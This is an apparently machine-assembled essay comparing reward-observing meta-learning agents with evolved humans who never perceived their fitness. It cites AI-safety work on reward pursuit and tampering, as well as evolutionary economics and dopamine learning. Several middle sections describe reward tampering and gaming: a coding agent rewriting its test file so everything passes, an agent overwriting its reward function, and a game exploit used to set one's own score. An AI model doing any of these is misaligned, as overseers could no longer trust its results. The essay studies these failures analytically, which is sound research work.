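# Agents that see their own reward and organisms that never saw their fitness

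## The two cases and what it means to have access to a score

Natural selection and machine learning both shape agents according to a score. In evolution the score is inclusive fitness, an organism's effect on the reproduction of its genes, with effects on relatives weighted by how closely related they are. In reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which programs improve by trial and error, the score is a number called the reward. Human foragers ate, mated and raised children without ever seeing their inclusive fitness. A memory-based meta-learner, by contrast, receives its latest reward as an input at every step. It is a neural network that learns, over many tasks, how to adapt to a new one through its memory, with no further change to its weights (the numbers that determine how it responds to its inputs). Writers on AI safety often cite humans as proof that an agent need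 not want the thing that shaped it. Meta-learners are a natural place to look at how far that lesson depends on the score having been invisible.

Beck, Vuorio and colleagues (2023), in *A Survey of Meta-Reinforcement Learning*, set out the standard vocabulary. At each step the agent is in some state and takes an action; the environment then moves to a new state and issues a reward, $r_t$. A policy, $\pi(a \mid s)$, is the rule that turns a state into probabilities of actions. An episode is a run of such steps from a fresh starting state. Training looks for the policy with the highest expected return,

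$$J(\pi) = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{T} \gamma^t r_t\right],$$

where the discount factor $\gamma$, between 0 and 1, can make later rewards count for less. In the racing game that Hoppmann and Scholz (2026), in *Meta-Learning and Meta-Reinforcement Learning*, use as their example, an episode is one race and the reward is 1 at the finish and 0 everywhere else. A discount below 1 is then the only thing that makes a fast finish worth more than a slow one. The reward enters $J$, which the training procedure tries to raise. It is absent from $\pi(a \mid s)$: in the ordinary set-up the policy picks its action from the state alone.

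Meta-reinforcement learning has two nested learning processes. The outer loop runs slowly across many tasks and learns a learning algorithm, which then learns within a single task as the inner loop. *Discovering Temporal Structure* (2025), an overview of a neighbouring field, makes the same distinction. In memory-based meta-reinforcement learning, both loops run in one network. *Causal Reasoning from Meta-reinforcement Learning* (2019) places the outer loop in the changes to the network's weights and the inner loop in its activations, the temporary internal state it carries from step to step, where learning can continue after the weights have stopped changing. *RL²* (Duan, Schulman and colleagues, 2016) describes an early system of this kind, inspired by the way animals use prior knowledge to learn a new task in a few tries.

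Beck and colleagues call the agent's whole encounter with one task a trial, or a *lifetime*. A lifetime may hold several episodes. The outer loop adjusts the weights $\theta$ to raise the return summed over those episodes $\tau$ and averaged over tasks $\mathcal{M}$:

$$\mathcal{J}(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{\mathcal{M}}\left[\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{\tau} G(\tau)\right]\right],$$

with $G(\tau)$ the discounted return of one episode. (Some versions leave the first few episodes out of the sum, so that the agent can explore for free.) At the start of a lifetime the agent does not know which task it has drawn, and the unknown part includes the reward function. So the input at each step has to contain the last reward along with the state and the last action, $o_t = (s_t, a_{t-1}, r_{t-1})$, which is unusual among problems with hidden information.

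A pair of slot machines with unknown odds is about the simplest case. In *Learning to reinforcement learn*, Wang, Kurth-Nelson and colleagues (2016) drew new odds for each episode and let a network choose an arm a hundred times. Only the payouts distinguish a good arm from a bad one. When the researchers removed the reward from the network's input, the network's performance fell to chance.

The biological score needs a more careful definition. W. D. Hamilton introduced inclusive fitness in 1964 as a property of an individual organism. *The inclusive fitness controversy* gives his definition as the sum of the effects that the organism's behaviour has on reproductive success, weighted by coefficients of relatedness. Full siblings have a coefficient of one half, so a woman whose help lets her sister raise two more children adds as much to the sum as she would by raising one more child of her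 own.

Organisms look as if they were designed to maximize their inclusive fitness. *Inclusive fitness and folk inclusive fitness* stresses how useful this approximation has been, but notes that some biologists dispute how well it predicts behaviour. *Inclusive fitness is an indispensable approximation for understanding organismal design* adds the condition that fitness effects add up without interacting, and traces the appearance of design to changes in gene frequency. Selection changes those frequencies without anyone or anything calculating inclusive fitness.

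| | Human forager | Memory-based meta-learner |
|---|---|---|
| Outer loop | Natural selection, over generations | Reinforcement learning, over many tasks |
| What the outer loop scores | Inclusive fitness | Total reward in a lifetime on one task |
| What it changes | Gene frequencies in a population | The network's weights |
| Inner loop | Learning within one life | Changes in activations, with fixed weights |
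| What the agent receives | Tastes, pains, sights; no reading of fitness | Current state, last action, last reward |

The forager couldn't observe her fitness, but she had signals that correlated with it in her environment. Eliezer Yudkowsky gives the example of taste in *Adaptation-Executers, Not Fitness-Maximizers*. Fifty thousand years ago, taste led people to sugar and fat, which were scarce and vital. Sweetness was a proxy, which is something an agent pursues in place of the score it correlates with. People are still drawn to sweetness in countries where calories are now plentiful.

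The table obscures one difference between the two cases. The network's reward is a number stored at some location in a computer, with a value at each step. Inclusive fitness is a quantity that theorists use to summarize what selection favours, so the forager had no stored value to observe or tamper with.

### Reading, knowing and writing

"Access to a score" can mean receiving its value (read access), understanding what it measures (knowledge), or being able to change how it is computed or recorded (write access). An agent can have any one of these without the others.

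The slot-machine network can only read its reward. It receives the number at each step and processes it with a 48-unit memory. It gets no description of the training procedure, and its only actions are pulling the two arms. Agents can also differ in what they read and how easily. Evan Hubinger's post of research proposals, *Concrete experiments in inner alignment*, suggests comparing agents that see the previous step's reward with agents that see in advance what each available action would earn. It also suggests adding noise to this information or making the agent work to obtain it. All these agents would count as "seeing the reward", but there is no reason to expect them to behave the same way.

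A person who has learned about Darwin's theory can say roughly what selection favoured in her ancestors, and with Hamilton's weights she can say it more exactly, but she has no sense organ that measures her own fitness. Joe Carlsmith points out in *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be* that natural selection could not have aimed human motives directly at inclusive fitness, because humans lacked the concept until quite recently. He also grants that someone can understand a concept without being motivated by it. Language models, which are programs that learn from huge bodies of text, can be in much the same position as the person who has learned about Darwin, because their training text may describe how developers score such models even when their inputs include no reward.

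An agent has write access to its score when it can change how the score is produced. Suppose developers train a program to write software and reward it for every test its code passes. If the program can edit the file that contains the tests, it can earn the reward either by repairing the code or by rewriting the file so that everything passes. Pulling the better arm of a slot machine or having another child also raises a score, but neither changes how the score is produced.

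The danger is general because the reward function is typically just another computer program running on a machine nearby, as Everitt, Hutter and colleagues (2019) observe in *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning*. Tampering becomes possible when the agent acts in the same environment that computes its reward. Designers may grant this access unintentionally. Everitt and colleagues cite a bug in some versions of Super Mario that lets a player execute arbitrary code through a particular sequence of ordinary moves. A sufficiently capable player could in principle use it to set its own score, whereas no sequence of pulls would let the slot-machine network do so.

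### Two copies of the reward, and what the designer wanted

The word "reward" also covers several quantities that usually agree but sometimes differ. In the setup Wang and colleagues describe, the network receives the reward as an input, and the procedure that tunes the weights receives the same information in parallel. The training reward is the number the tuning procedure uses, and the displayed reward is the copy the network receives. The intended objective is what the designer hoped the training reward would measure.

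During ordinary training, the copy of the reward that updates the weights equals the copy displayed to the agent, unless noise or a wiring fault makes them differ. When training ends, the experimenters freeze the weights, so reward no longer updates them, but the agent still sees the display and adapts its behavior to it. An experimenter can then display any number. Hubinger's post proposes training an agent that sees its previous reward, changing the display at test time, and measuring whether the agent keeps to the old reward or follows the new one. This test only works on an agent that can see its reward.

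The gap between training reward and intended objective is older and better known. Anthropic's *Sycophancy to subterfuge* (2024) likens it to teaching to the test, where pupils are prepared for exams at the expense of a broader education. *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (2018) distinguishes two ways an agent can get unearned reward. In reward gaming, the agent exploits a mistake in what the reward function rewards, and in reward tampering, it interferes with the process that computes the reward.

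A small grid world from Everitt and colleagues illustrates the difference between gaming a reward function and tampering with it. An agent pushes rocks and diamonds around, and its reward is the number of diamonds in a goal area minus the number of rocks. Suppose a programmer gets the sign wrong and the function rewards rocks. An agent that fills the goal area with rocks is gaming the function, which still works as written. An agent is tampering if it overwrites the function to always return the maximum, or feeds it false information about where the diamonds are. A more accurate reward function can fix gaming, at least in principle, but tampering may require more secure software and hardware.

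Everitt and colleagues contrast the intended reward with the *observed* reward, which they define as both the output of the reward process and the input to the agent. This single term covers both the reward used in training and the reward displayed to the agent. That is enough for studying tampering, but too coarse for studying what an agent learns from the display, since Hubinger's test is designed to make the two disagree. Evolution has a counterpart only to the training reward, because the forager never saw its fitness and there was no designer whose intention fitness could fail to capture.

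### Pursuit, tampering and the phrase "RL agent"

Access to a score raises two questions that people tend to conflate: whether it leads an agent to pursue the score for its own sake, and whether it leads the agent to tamper with the score.

Alex Turner's essay *Reward is not the optimization target* offers a usable behavioural test for whether an agent pursues reward. Turner calls an agent a reward optimizer if it gets a lot of reward and reliably prefers reward without the task to the task without reward. If the task is eating pizza, such an agent would take the reward and leave the pizza. An agent can pass this test without explicitly representing reward. People now have a similar choice, because they can have genetic children without family life by donating sperm or eggs. In *Utility ≠ Reward*, Vladimir Mikulik argues that donation would be far more mainstream if people cared about replication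 directly.

Mikulik also argues that reward cannot be the policy's objective in standard reinforcement learning. The policy makes each decision independently of the reward, which only changes the policy between actions, and "one cannot be pursuing something one has no direct access to." This looks too strong as a general principle. Someone who has read Darwin could use that knowledge to try to leave as many descendants as possible, without any measure of her fitness. The principle also doesn't rule out pursuit by a meta-learner, which does observe its reward. But that doesn't show that the meta-learner pursues reward. It may use the payout as evidence about which arm is good, and its behaviour at the slot machine looks the same either way.

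An agent can tamper with its reward only if it has write access and enough competence to use it. Ability is also a condition in Everitt and colleagues' definition, under which an agent has an instrumental goal to cause an event if it can cause the event and the event increases its observed reward. The slot-machine network might aim only at its payouts and still have no way to tamper. Conversely, the software-writing program might edit its test file without aiming at reward, if training strengthened such edits because they happened to precede reward.

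Part of the confusion comes from the phrase "RL (reinforcement learning) agent", which has two meanings, as Wei Dai pointed out to Hubinger in a comment on the proposal to display and then alter the reward. Sometimes it means a policy that a reinforcement learning algorithm has trained, and sometimes an agent that maximizes the expected value of a reward it receives as input, such as AIXI, Marcus Hutter's mathematical idealization of a perfect reward-maximizer. An agent of the first kind need not be one of the second. Hubinger replied that he always meant the first, and that the other usage seemed to assume that training with reward produces an agent that tries to get reward. Dai answered that the phrase originally meant something like an agent designed to solve a reinforcement learning problem, and that many people still wrote as if maximizing reward were part of its meaning.

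Everitt and colleagues state in a footnote that they call any agent that optimizes a reward signal an RL agent. Their conclusion that RL agents will often have an instrumental goal to tamper is therefore about agents that optimize reward. It applies to a trained network only if training has produced such an agent, and we can't tell that from the definition.

The double meaning has roots in reinforcement learning theory. Abel, Ho and Harutyunyan (2024) list the reward hypothesis among the field's dogmas. It holds that all goals can be well thought of as maximizing a reward signal. Someone who accepts it will easily slip from "trained by reward" to "after reward". The same problem appears in work on natural agents. De Font Reaulx finds that theorists expect whatever plays the part of reward in us to be both simple enough to serve as an innate update signal and what the agent is trying to achieve.

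Dai suggested saying "RL-trained agent" for the first sense and "reward-maximizer" for the second. As an example of how to use the terms, Dai wrote that an RL-trained agent without direct access to its step rewards during training seems less likely to become a reward-maximizer.

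## Why organisms never perceived their fitness

Organisms can't sense their inclusive fitness as they sense sugar on the tongue, because nothing that reaches the body carries its value. Inclusive fitness is a sum of effects on reproduction, and when an organism acts, most of those effects are in the future and many are in other bodies. A woman who shares food with her nephew slightly improves his chance of surviving the winter, and so raises the number of children he can expect to have. Those children would be born long after she shared the food, and possibly after her death.

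An organ for sensing fitness would also have to detect how many surviving children others had. *Thoughts on Evo-Bio Math and Mesa-Optimization*, an essay on biologists' mathematics and its bearing on AI, stresses that selection in sexual species works on relative fitness. A gene gains when its carriers' share of the species' descendants grows, whatever happens to the total. Having three surviving children is a success if the neighbours average two, but a failure if they average four.

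Even a complete count of an organism's descendants might not reveal its fitness. In *The Past Explains the Present*, the evolutionary psychologists Tooby and Cosmides (1990) define fitness as the expected outcome of a design, not the number of offspring a particular individual has. A skilled hunter killed by lightning at fifteen leaves no children, yet people built like him may still reproduce more on average than their rivals. An organ that measured his fitness would have to average over the other ways his life could have gone. Tooby and Cosmides add that a body contains sets of genes that are passed on in different ways, such as those on the X chromosome and those outside the cell nucleus, and what best spreads one set may not best spread another. They conclude that fitness cannot be a property of an individual. Hamilton did assign fitness to individuals, but under either definition the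 forager had no signal of it to perceive.

### Working out Hamilton's rule by hand

Hamilton's rule gives the condition under which selection favours helping a relative:

$$rb > c.$$

Here $r$ is the coefficient of relatedness between helper and recipient, $b$ is the number of extra offspring the recipient gains from the help, and $c$ is the number the helper loses by giving it. The rule summarizes all the occasions on which carriers of a gene give such help, so an ancestor would have found it harder to apply to a single meal.

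Suppose that giving the meal to her sister reduces the number of children she can expect to raise by 0.02, so that a hundred women who gave such meals would raise two fewer children between them. Suppose it increases her sister's number by 0.05. If they are full sisters, $r$ is one half, $rb$ is 0.025, and she should share. If they have different fathers, $r$ is one quarter, $rb$ is 0.0125, and she should eat the meal herself. The right choice depends on who fathered the sister, which perhaps nobody in the camp knows for certain, and on differences of a few hundredths of a child, which nobody could observe in a lifetime.

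She had a cue in place of $r$. Tooby and Cosmides describe a mechanism, named after the anthropologist Edvard Westermarck, that uses close contact in the first years of life as a sign of kinship, at least for avoiding incest. Two people who grew up together feel little sexual interest in each other later. The cue was reliable among foragers because children who shared a hearth were mostly siblings. But the mechanism responds to shared childhood rather than to relatedness itself. Israeli kibbutzim, which were communal settlements, brought up unrelated children in small groups from infancy, and the mechanism left those children uninterested in one another as partners. Tooby and Cosmides see nothing particularly adaptive in this result.

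A pregnant woman cannot perceive what a plant toxin does to her embryo, but she can taste bitterness. Symons (1990), in *Adaptiveness and Adaptation*, reports Margie Profet's proposal that the nausea of early pregnancy protects the embryo by making pungent and bitter foods repellent while its organs form. If Profet is right, this nausea evolved because it reduced a danger to reproduction, and it works even if the mother does not know the danger exists.

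### Executing adaptations

Symons, Tooby and Cosmides were arguing against a common habit among students of behaviour at the time, who treated organisms as striving for fitness and then looked for ways their present conduct served it. Robin Dunbar, for example, had suggested in 1988 that the variety of social systems within a species might come from a single deep rule, such as rearing as many offspring to maturity as possible. Symons replied that a mind with only this rule would be like a chess program consisting of the instruction "win", which specifies the result but not how to find the moves. He relied on Cosmides and Tooby's *From Evolution to Behavior* (1987) for the stronger claim that a mind could not be a general fitness maximizer even in theory.

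The alternative is that organisms execute adaptations. An adaptation, in Tooby and Cosmides' usage, is an inherited mechanism that spread because it helped to propagate the genes that build it in past environments. It keeps working in the same way when those environments change. LessWrong Wiki's *Adaptation executors* quotes their explanation: natural selection cannot "see" an individual in a specific situation and tailor its behaviour to suit. Selection can only change which mechanisms are common, and those mechanisms then operate in whatever situations arise.

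As the LessWrong Wiki points out, if taste buds maximized fitness, people who ate too many calories and too few vitamins would begin to find lettuce delicious and cheeseburgers unpleasant. *Adaptation-Executers, Not Fitness-Maximizers* adds that nobody deliberately aiming at inclusive fitness would eat a cookie unless they were starving.

Symons gives a grimmer example, the Efe, foragers of the Ituri Forest in central Africa who had recently acquired tobacco and cannabis. About half the men and a third of the women smoked, which obviously harmed their health. The ethnographer Robert Bailey had known Efe to walk four and a half hours to a village, work there for two hours and walk back the same day, for a supply that lasted twelve hours. Men who smoked were poorer, and poorer men had more trouble finding wives. A researcher who believes that people maximize fitness has to search for a hidden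 benefit in smoking. Symons expects none and treats the habit as a clue to which brain mechanisms the drugs act on.

### When wanting descendants would be enough

In *The Biological Basis of Economic Behavior*, the economist Arthur Robson (2001) uses chess to explain why real players need more than the goal of winning. A program with only that goal would play perfectly if it could search every line to the end of the game. Deep Blue, which beat the world champion in 1997, could examine all combinations of moves only a short way ahead. Beyond that, it had to score positions by the pieces left on the board and their arrangement. Robson writes that the score for each piece could come from a statistical analysis of many complete games, as an estimate of how much that piece adds to the chance of winning. Tastes for food and sex may serve the same purpose for an animal that can't foresee its descendants.

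*Information, evolution and utility* (Samuelson and Swinkels, 2006) models this idea with a single decision. An agent can accept or reject an option, such as food that is risky to reach. It survives long enough to reproduce with probability $p$ if it accepts and $q$ if it rejects. It doesn't know $p$ or $q$, but it gets a noisy signal about each, $s_p$ and $s_q$, and turns these into estimates with a rule $\varphi$. The key restriction is that it must use the same $\varphi$ for every signal, although some signals are more reliable than others.

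The agent gets a utility of 1 from success and a utility of $y$ from the act of accepting, whatever comes of it. An agent with $y = 0$ cares only about descendants, and one with a positive $y$ likes eating for its own sake. It accepts when

$$y + \varphi(s_p) > \varphi(s_q).$$

Let $\Delta = p - q$ be the true advantage of accepting and $\delta = \varphi(s_p) - \varphi(s_q)$ the advantage as the agent estimates it. The agent then accepts whenever $\delta > -y$. Samuelson and Swinkels prove that the value of $y$ with the highest rate of success satisfies

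$$\mathbb{E}[\Delta \mid \delta = -y] = 0.$$

When the agent is exactly undecided, eating and refusing should be equally good on average. If eating is better on those occasions, a slightly stronger taste for food would raise the rate of success, and selection will strengthen the taste until the advantage is gone. A desire for descendants alone is best only when $\mathbb{E}[\Delta \mid \delta = 0] = 0$, that is, when options the agent judges equal are equal on average.

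One of their examples shows how easily this fails. In it, $p$ is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1, and the agent observes it perfectly. $q$ is always one third, but the agent's signal about $q$ is pure noise, also spread evenly between 0 and 1. The agent takes both signals at face value. When it thinks the two options are equal, accepting is better by one sixth on average, and the best value of $y$ is one third. An agent that wants only descendants succeeds 50 per cent of the time, one with the right added taste for the option succeeds about 52.5 per cent of the time, and one with perfect knowledge would succeed 55.6 per cent of the time. The taste therefore recovers nearly half of what the agent loses through bad information, without improving the information.

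The best taste for an option also need not match the option's average worth. Samuelson and Swinkels construct a case in which the agent overestimates the option on average, yet selection still favours a taste that makes the agent more inclined to accept it, because the error that matters is the one in close decisions. This effect can grow stronger as the agent's beliefs become less informative. They suggest blinking as an example, since people can hold their eyes open for only a few seconds before the urge to blink becomes too strong, and an ancestor would hardly ever have had reliable information that not blinking was a good idea.

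Samuelson and Swinkels argue that selection shaped desires instead of improving beliefs because a mutation can easily make sexual desire a bit stronger or weaker. They say it is vastly harder to build an animal that knows a random sexual encounter has about a 2 per cent chance of leading to a successful birth, and how that chance varies with a partner's age and health. They make a similar comparison between grammar and nutrition. The basics of grammar, for which people seem to have some inborn equipment, fit in a couple of dozen pages. Even today's rudimentary knowledge of nutrition would fill thousands of pages, and would probably still guide a person less well than appetite does.

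The same reasoning explains temptation. A hunter may have good reasons to think today's hunt too dangerous, since he can observe the tracks and the weather. His belief that food is plentiful, and that he can safely leave a cooked steak uneaten, is less trustworthy, because famines are rare and he may never have lived through one. Selection would therefore favor giving his beliefs more weight in deciding whether to hunt than in deciding whether to eat. One way to do this is to make the sight of an uneaten steak unpleasant. On this account, the conflict felt by the diner who wishes the cashews had stayed in the pantry is not a malfunction but the effect of a mechanism that once improved decisions.

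Robson adds that an animal has too few young to learn by trial which of two ways of living produces more of them. The shared meal, for example, changed a woman's expected number of children by 0.02. If the number of children varies among women with a variance of about 3, a researcher would have to compare 60,000 women who gave such meals with 60,000 who did not before a difference of that size was two standard errors from zero. A forager has only one life to learn from, but meals come every day. If selection has already tied the pleasure of eating to the usual effect of food on reproduction, the animal can learn from meals, and its tastes stand in for the experience of a great many ancestors.

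Animals learn well from food. Robson describes a 1978 experiment in which great tits chose between two sources of food with unknown odds, much like the two slot machines that Wang and colleagues gave their network. The birds gave up some food at first to find out which source was better, and came within 5 per cent of the theoretical maximum. Robson proves a kind of converse in a companion paper, *Why Would Nature Give Individuals Utility Functions?* (2001). An animal whose rule for choosing does as well as possible by evolution's standard, whatever the unknown odds, must choose as if it had a utility function derived from the expected rate of offspring. This function is implicit in the animal's choices, and the animal need not represent it anywhere.

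Rayo and Robson (2012), in *Biology and the Arguments of Utility*, ask why evolution did not give people a desire for offspring alone. They describe natural selection as if it were an employer, Nature, who chooses an employee's desires. Over the generations, Nature has acquired information $s$ about things that stay constant, such as the value of fatty food. The individual has local information $t$, such as where the prey is today. An individual who knew both would do best with a desire for offspring and nothing else. But people are not born knowing $s$, so selection has to put it into their desires.

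Their simplest example has an exact solution. Let $x$ be the individual's action and $\sigma$ the action that would really be best, and let fitness be $y = -(x - \sigma)^2$, so that it falls as $x$ moves away from $\sigma$. (In this model $y$ stands for fitness and no longer for a taste.) Both $s$ and $t$ are noisy estimates of $\sigma$. The best action given both is a weighted average,

$$x^* = \lambda s + (1 - \lambda)t,$$

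where $\lambda$, between 0 and 1, is Nature's share of the total precision. An individual who knows only $t$ will choose this action if its utility is

$$U = y - \frac{\lambda}{1-\lambda}(x - s)^2.$$

The added term penalizes departures from what worked for the ancestors. If $s$ is 10, $t$ is 6, and Nature's information is three times as precise as the individual's, then $\lambda$ is three quarters. Someone who wanted only offspring would choose 6, while someone with the extra desire chooses 9, which is the best choice available even though by their own estimate it means fewer offspring. As the individual's information becomes more precise relative to Nature's, $\lambda$ falls towards zero and the extra desire disappears.

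Rayo and Robson illustrate the weighting with a walk across Baffin Island in the Canadian Arctic. Hikers worry more about polar bears than about rivers, although rivers are the greater danger in total because there are so many to cross. A strong built-in fear of large animals with fangs does little harm, because people seldom have a good reason to approach one. They often have good reasons to cross a river, so that decision is better left to the hiker's own judgment.

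These models show that a desire for descendants would have been sufficient if the forager could have forecast, before she chose, how each act would affect how many of her descendants survived. The forecast would have given her $p$ and $q$ directly, and in the model of Samuelson and Swinkels she would then have needed no separate taste. A running count of surviving descendants would not have been enough, because it would have reached her late and would not have shown which of her acts had added to it. Hubinger drew the same distinction between agents that see their previous reward and agents that see in advance what reward each action would bring.

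The models also assume a desire for descendants. In Samuelson and Swinkels the agent always wants success, and the model explains only why it also wants food. Rayo and Robson likewise keep offspring in the utility function, except in the limit where the individual's own information is worthless. Both models explain why selection would add other desires to a desire for descendants. Whether selection could install that desire in the first place, and how strongly, is a separate question that underlies much of the argument over what humans teach us about AI.

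### The dispute over the lesson

Yudkowsky and his frequent co-author Nate Soares, who both argue that advanced AI is likely to be catastrophic, see a warning in this history. Our ancestors could not reason about genetic fitness. When their descendants gained that ability, they did not start using it to decide how to eat and mate, and they invented condoms. Few people would give up their enjoyment of beautiful scenery for a calculation that found safe, fertile places more reliably, though a fitness maximizer would. If selection on a single simple score produced creatures like this, then training an AI on an exact score does not ensure that it will adopt that score as its goal once it can understand the score.

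Some critics of the argument deny that there was a single score. They hold that fitness measures how strongly selection acts on a trait at a given time and place, and is not something selection steadily pushed towards. For example, selection can favor bacteria that make a poison and its antidote, and later, when the balance of the population has changed, favor those that make neither. A game-playing program that trains by winning has a more stable target, because what counts as a win doesn't change. *Concepts of fitness and selection* gives the critics some support. It compares four definitions of fitness, including inclusive fitness, and argues that under each one fitness can be understood as a measure of the intensity of selection. It also argues that biologists can state the basic theory of evolution without mentioning fitness.

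I would be easy to make too much of this.

Selection can favour a trait at one time and its opposite at another while its standard, relative success in leaving copies, stays the same. The critics' related point is harder to answer. Many different scores fit the record of evolution equally well, such as copies of genes in literal DNA, copies in any chemical that does the same work, or copies in an accurate simulation. These scores have always agreed, so nothing in the past settles which of them people were "for", and a person who sincerely wished to serve the process that made her could not know which to pursue.

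Other critics accept that there was a score and say that humans have done extremely well by it. There are billions of people and comparatively few of any other ape. Kings and nobles planned marriages to extend their bloodlines, and a Sumerian who lived for the success of his children and kin wanted something very close to inclusive fitness, a concept nobody defined until 1964. These critics argue that we should judge the species rather than the individual, because selection acts on many imperfect variants at once, and that the human brain is a success by that measure.

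Symons reports Tooby's remark that people cannot have behaved too maladaptively since the invention of farming, given how much their numbers have grown. But we would expect this growth if old adaptations still worked tolerably well in new surroundings, so it is poor evidence that people aim at fitness. Population size is also the wrong measure if fitness means a share of the species' descendants, because doubling the population does not raise the average person's share.

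Part of the disagreement comes from conflating two claims. The first is that selecting agents by a score need not produce agents that want the score, and the example of humans is enough to establish this. The second, stronger claim is that such agents will depart drastically from the score once they become capable. Humans are weak evidence for this claim because they are only one species, and their birth rates have been falling for only a few generations.

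### Why not a desire for grandchildren?

Carlsmith argued that selection could not aim our ancestors' motives at inclusive fitness because they had no concept of it. Our ancestors could see and count their grandchildren, so grandchildren are a good test of this explanation. The number of surviving grandchildren tracks inclusive fitness far better than the sweetness of food does, and it was the closest thing to a measure of fitness that any forager had. If the missing concept were the whole explanation, we would expect people to want grandchildren above nearly everything else.

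Many people want grandchildren, and selection may well have contributed to that desire. But on an ordinary day it is much weaker than their desire for comfort, status or company, and hardly anyone finds the idea of a hundred grandchildren more attractive than the idea of five. So something besides the lack of a concept of fitness must have kept selection from producing a stronger desire for descendants.

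The economic models suggest one possible explanation. A desire for grandchildren affects what a person does only through her beliefs about how to get them, and those beliefs concern events decades away. Selection could have strengthened the desire only if people planned with grandchildren in mind, carried out the plans, and left more descendants as a result than neighbours who followed their appetites. Where forecasts were poor or planning took time away from gathering food, the planners may not have left more descendants.

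Another possible explanation is that the genome limited what natural selection could build into a brain. *Deep Differences Between AIs and Evolved Species*, part of the online supplement to Yudkowsky and Soares's 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, notes that the results of natural selection had to fit into 3 billion DNA bases, about 750 megabytes, much of it repetitive, and that selection could add only a handful of bits per generation. Genes influence how a brain grows, but the brain later learns for itself what a grandchild is, and there may never have been a mutation that made that particular idea more attractive. Gradient training, the usual way of adjusting a neural network, changes every weight directly. So if the genome was the main obstacle, the human case is weaker evidence about networks than if the obstacle was poor foresight, which a network can share. Both explanations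 are conjectures, and they could both be true.

### Knowing about fitness since Darwin

People alive today can know what selection favoured, which makes them a natural experiment, if a weak one, in knowledge without read access.

Most people have never heard of inclusive fitness, but they don't need Hamilton's mathematics to know that they could have many more children. Symons observes that people in industrial societies typically choose to reproduce far below their potential. They know of couples much like themselves, with ordinary means, who have very large families, but few imitate them. Rayo and Robson cite the demographic transition, in which incomes rose and fertility fell, as striking evidence that people will give up expected offspring for other goods. Many countries now have too few births to replace their populations.

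Falling birth rates are still ambiguous evidence, because children are expensive and parents with fewer children can give each one a better start. Sperm donation, which Mikulik also cites, is much less ambiguous. Each child carries half the donor's genes, and he contributes almost nothing to raising the child, so the cost $c$ in Hamilton's rule is close to zero. Egg donation is more demanding for the donor, but someone else still raises the child. Yet most people who understand fitness, presumably including evolutionary biologists, do not donate. Some people do try to have as many genetic descendants as they can, and understanding fitness can help them, but it seldom seems to give people that aim.

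The comparison has no control group. Contraception, schooling and paid work for women spread over the same period as Darwin's theory, so nobody can separate their effects on family size from the effect of knowing the theory. This problem matters less for donation, where the question is why people who know about the opportunity ignore it.

The larger limitation is that humans have known about fitness for only a few generations. Darwin published *On the Origin of Species* in 1859, about six generations ago, and Hamilton defined inclusive fitness about two generations ago. In a hypothetical example in *Adaptation-Executers, Not Fitness-Maximizers*, a gene for a taste for sugar takes 2,763 generations to become universal. If some people inherit a tendency to want more descendants once they learn about fitness, their share of the population could grow for centuries before anyone noticed. Modern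 humans therefore show what happens when creatures with settled desires learn what shaped them, but not how thousands of further generations of selection would change those creatures. A network that comes to understand its score while still in training is closer to the second case.

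## The internal reward that brains do receive

The forager never perceived her fitness, but she did learn from an internal reward. When she bit into ripe fruit, her brain produced a signal that made her more likely to look for such fruit again. Yudkowsky and Soares base their warning on fitness, but the internal reward is much closer to the number that a meta-learner receives, and we can observe whether people pursue it.

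Steve Byrnes, a physicist who now works on AI safety, argues in *Intro to Brain-Like-AGI Safety* that the brain's reward function is centred on the hypothalamus and brainstem, beneath the cortex. This function treats pain as bad and eating when hungry as good. Byrnes believes that all human desires, even those for compassion and justice, come directly or indirectly from it. Asterisk's *The Sweet Lesson of Neuroscience* describes how Byrnes divides the brain into a learning subsystem, which changes with experience, and a mostly hardwired steering subsystem, which supplies the goals and rewards. Evolution built the steering subsystem, which gives us, for example, a taste for sugar.

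### Learning from surprise

Much of the brain's learning seems to depend on the difference between the reward it gets and the reward it expected. Reinforcement learning has a formula for this difference, the reward prediction error:

$$\delta_t = r_t + \gamma V(s_{t+1}) - V(s_t).$$

Here $r_t$ is the reward just received, $V(s)$ is the total future reward the learner expects from state $s$, and $\gamma$ is the discount factor. Suppose a monkey expects a drop of juice with 60 per cent probability and no reward afterwards. If the juice comes, the error is 1 − 0.6, or 0.4. If it doesn't, the error is −0.6. The learner moves its estimate a small step in the error's direction and becomes more likely to repeat actions that turned out better than expected. Once the estimate is right, the errors average zero and learning stops.

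The standard theory holds that brief changes in dopamine, a chemical messenger in the brain, carry this error. According to *Prefrontal cortex as a meta-reinforcement learning system* (Wang and Kurth-Nelson, 2018), the error changes the strength of connections in the striatum, a region beneath the cortex, so that behaviour improves with experience of actions and rewards. On this theory, a pleasure that the animal fully expects produces no burst of dopamine when it arrives, even though popular accounts call dopamine the pleasure chemical.

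The error also depends on what the animal knows. In one experiment that Wang and Kurth-Nelson discuss, monkeys looked at a target on the left or right of a screen. Only one side gave juice, and the rewarded side switched now and then. When a monkey found that one side had changed, its dopamine response to the other side changed too, before it had tried that side again. A simple running average of each side's rewards could not have produced this change. The dopamine signal reflected an inference, made somewhere in the monkey's brain, that the two sides were linked.

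### A meta-learner trained by dopamine

Wang and Kurth-Nelson, who also worked on the slot-machine network, explain the monkeys' dopamine by proposing that the brain contains a learner of the same kind. Neurons in the prefrontal cortex, at the front of the brain, carry information about recent choices, recent rewards and the current value of each option, which a learning algorithm would need to track. In their proposal, dopamine slowly adjusts the connections of the prefrontal network over many related tasks, and the resulting network learns each new task through its activity alone. The prefrontal cortex would then be a memory-based meta-learner, and its predictions would enter the dopamine error as the term $V$.

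They tested whether such training could reproduce a classic result by the psychologist Harry Harlow. In the 1940s Harlow showed monkeys two unfamiliar objects, one covering a well with food in it and the other covering an empty one. A monkey chose six times between the same two objects, which swapped sides at random, and then Harlow brought out a new pair. At first the monkeys took many trials to settle on the right object. After a lot of practice they needed just one. If the first object they chose had food under it, they stayed with it, and if it didn't, they switched to the other.

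In the simulation, a network chose between pairs of images on a virtual screen. Its inputs were the pixels, its last action and its last reward. A standard reinforcement learning procedure, standing in for dopamine, adjusted its weights. Like the monkeys, the trained network needed only one trial to learn which of two new images was rewarded, and its learning curves at successive stages of training closely resembled theirs. The published curves are averages over the 14 of 50 networks that reached the highest level of performance. The simulation therefore shows that dopamine-like training can produce the kind of learning Harlow observed, but not that it does so reliably.

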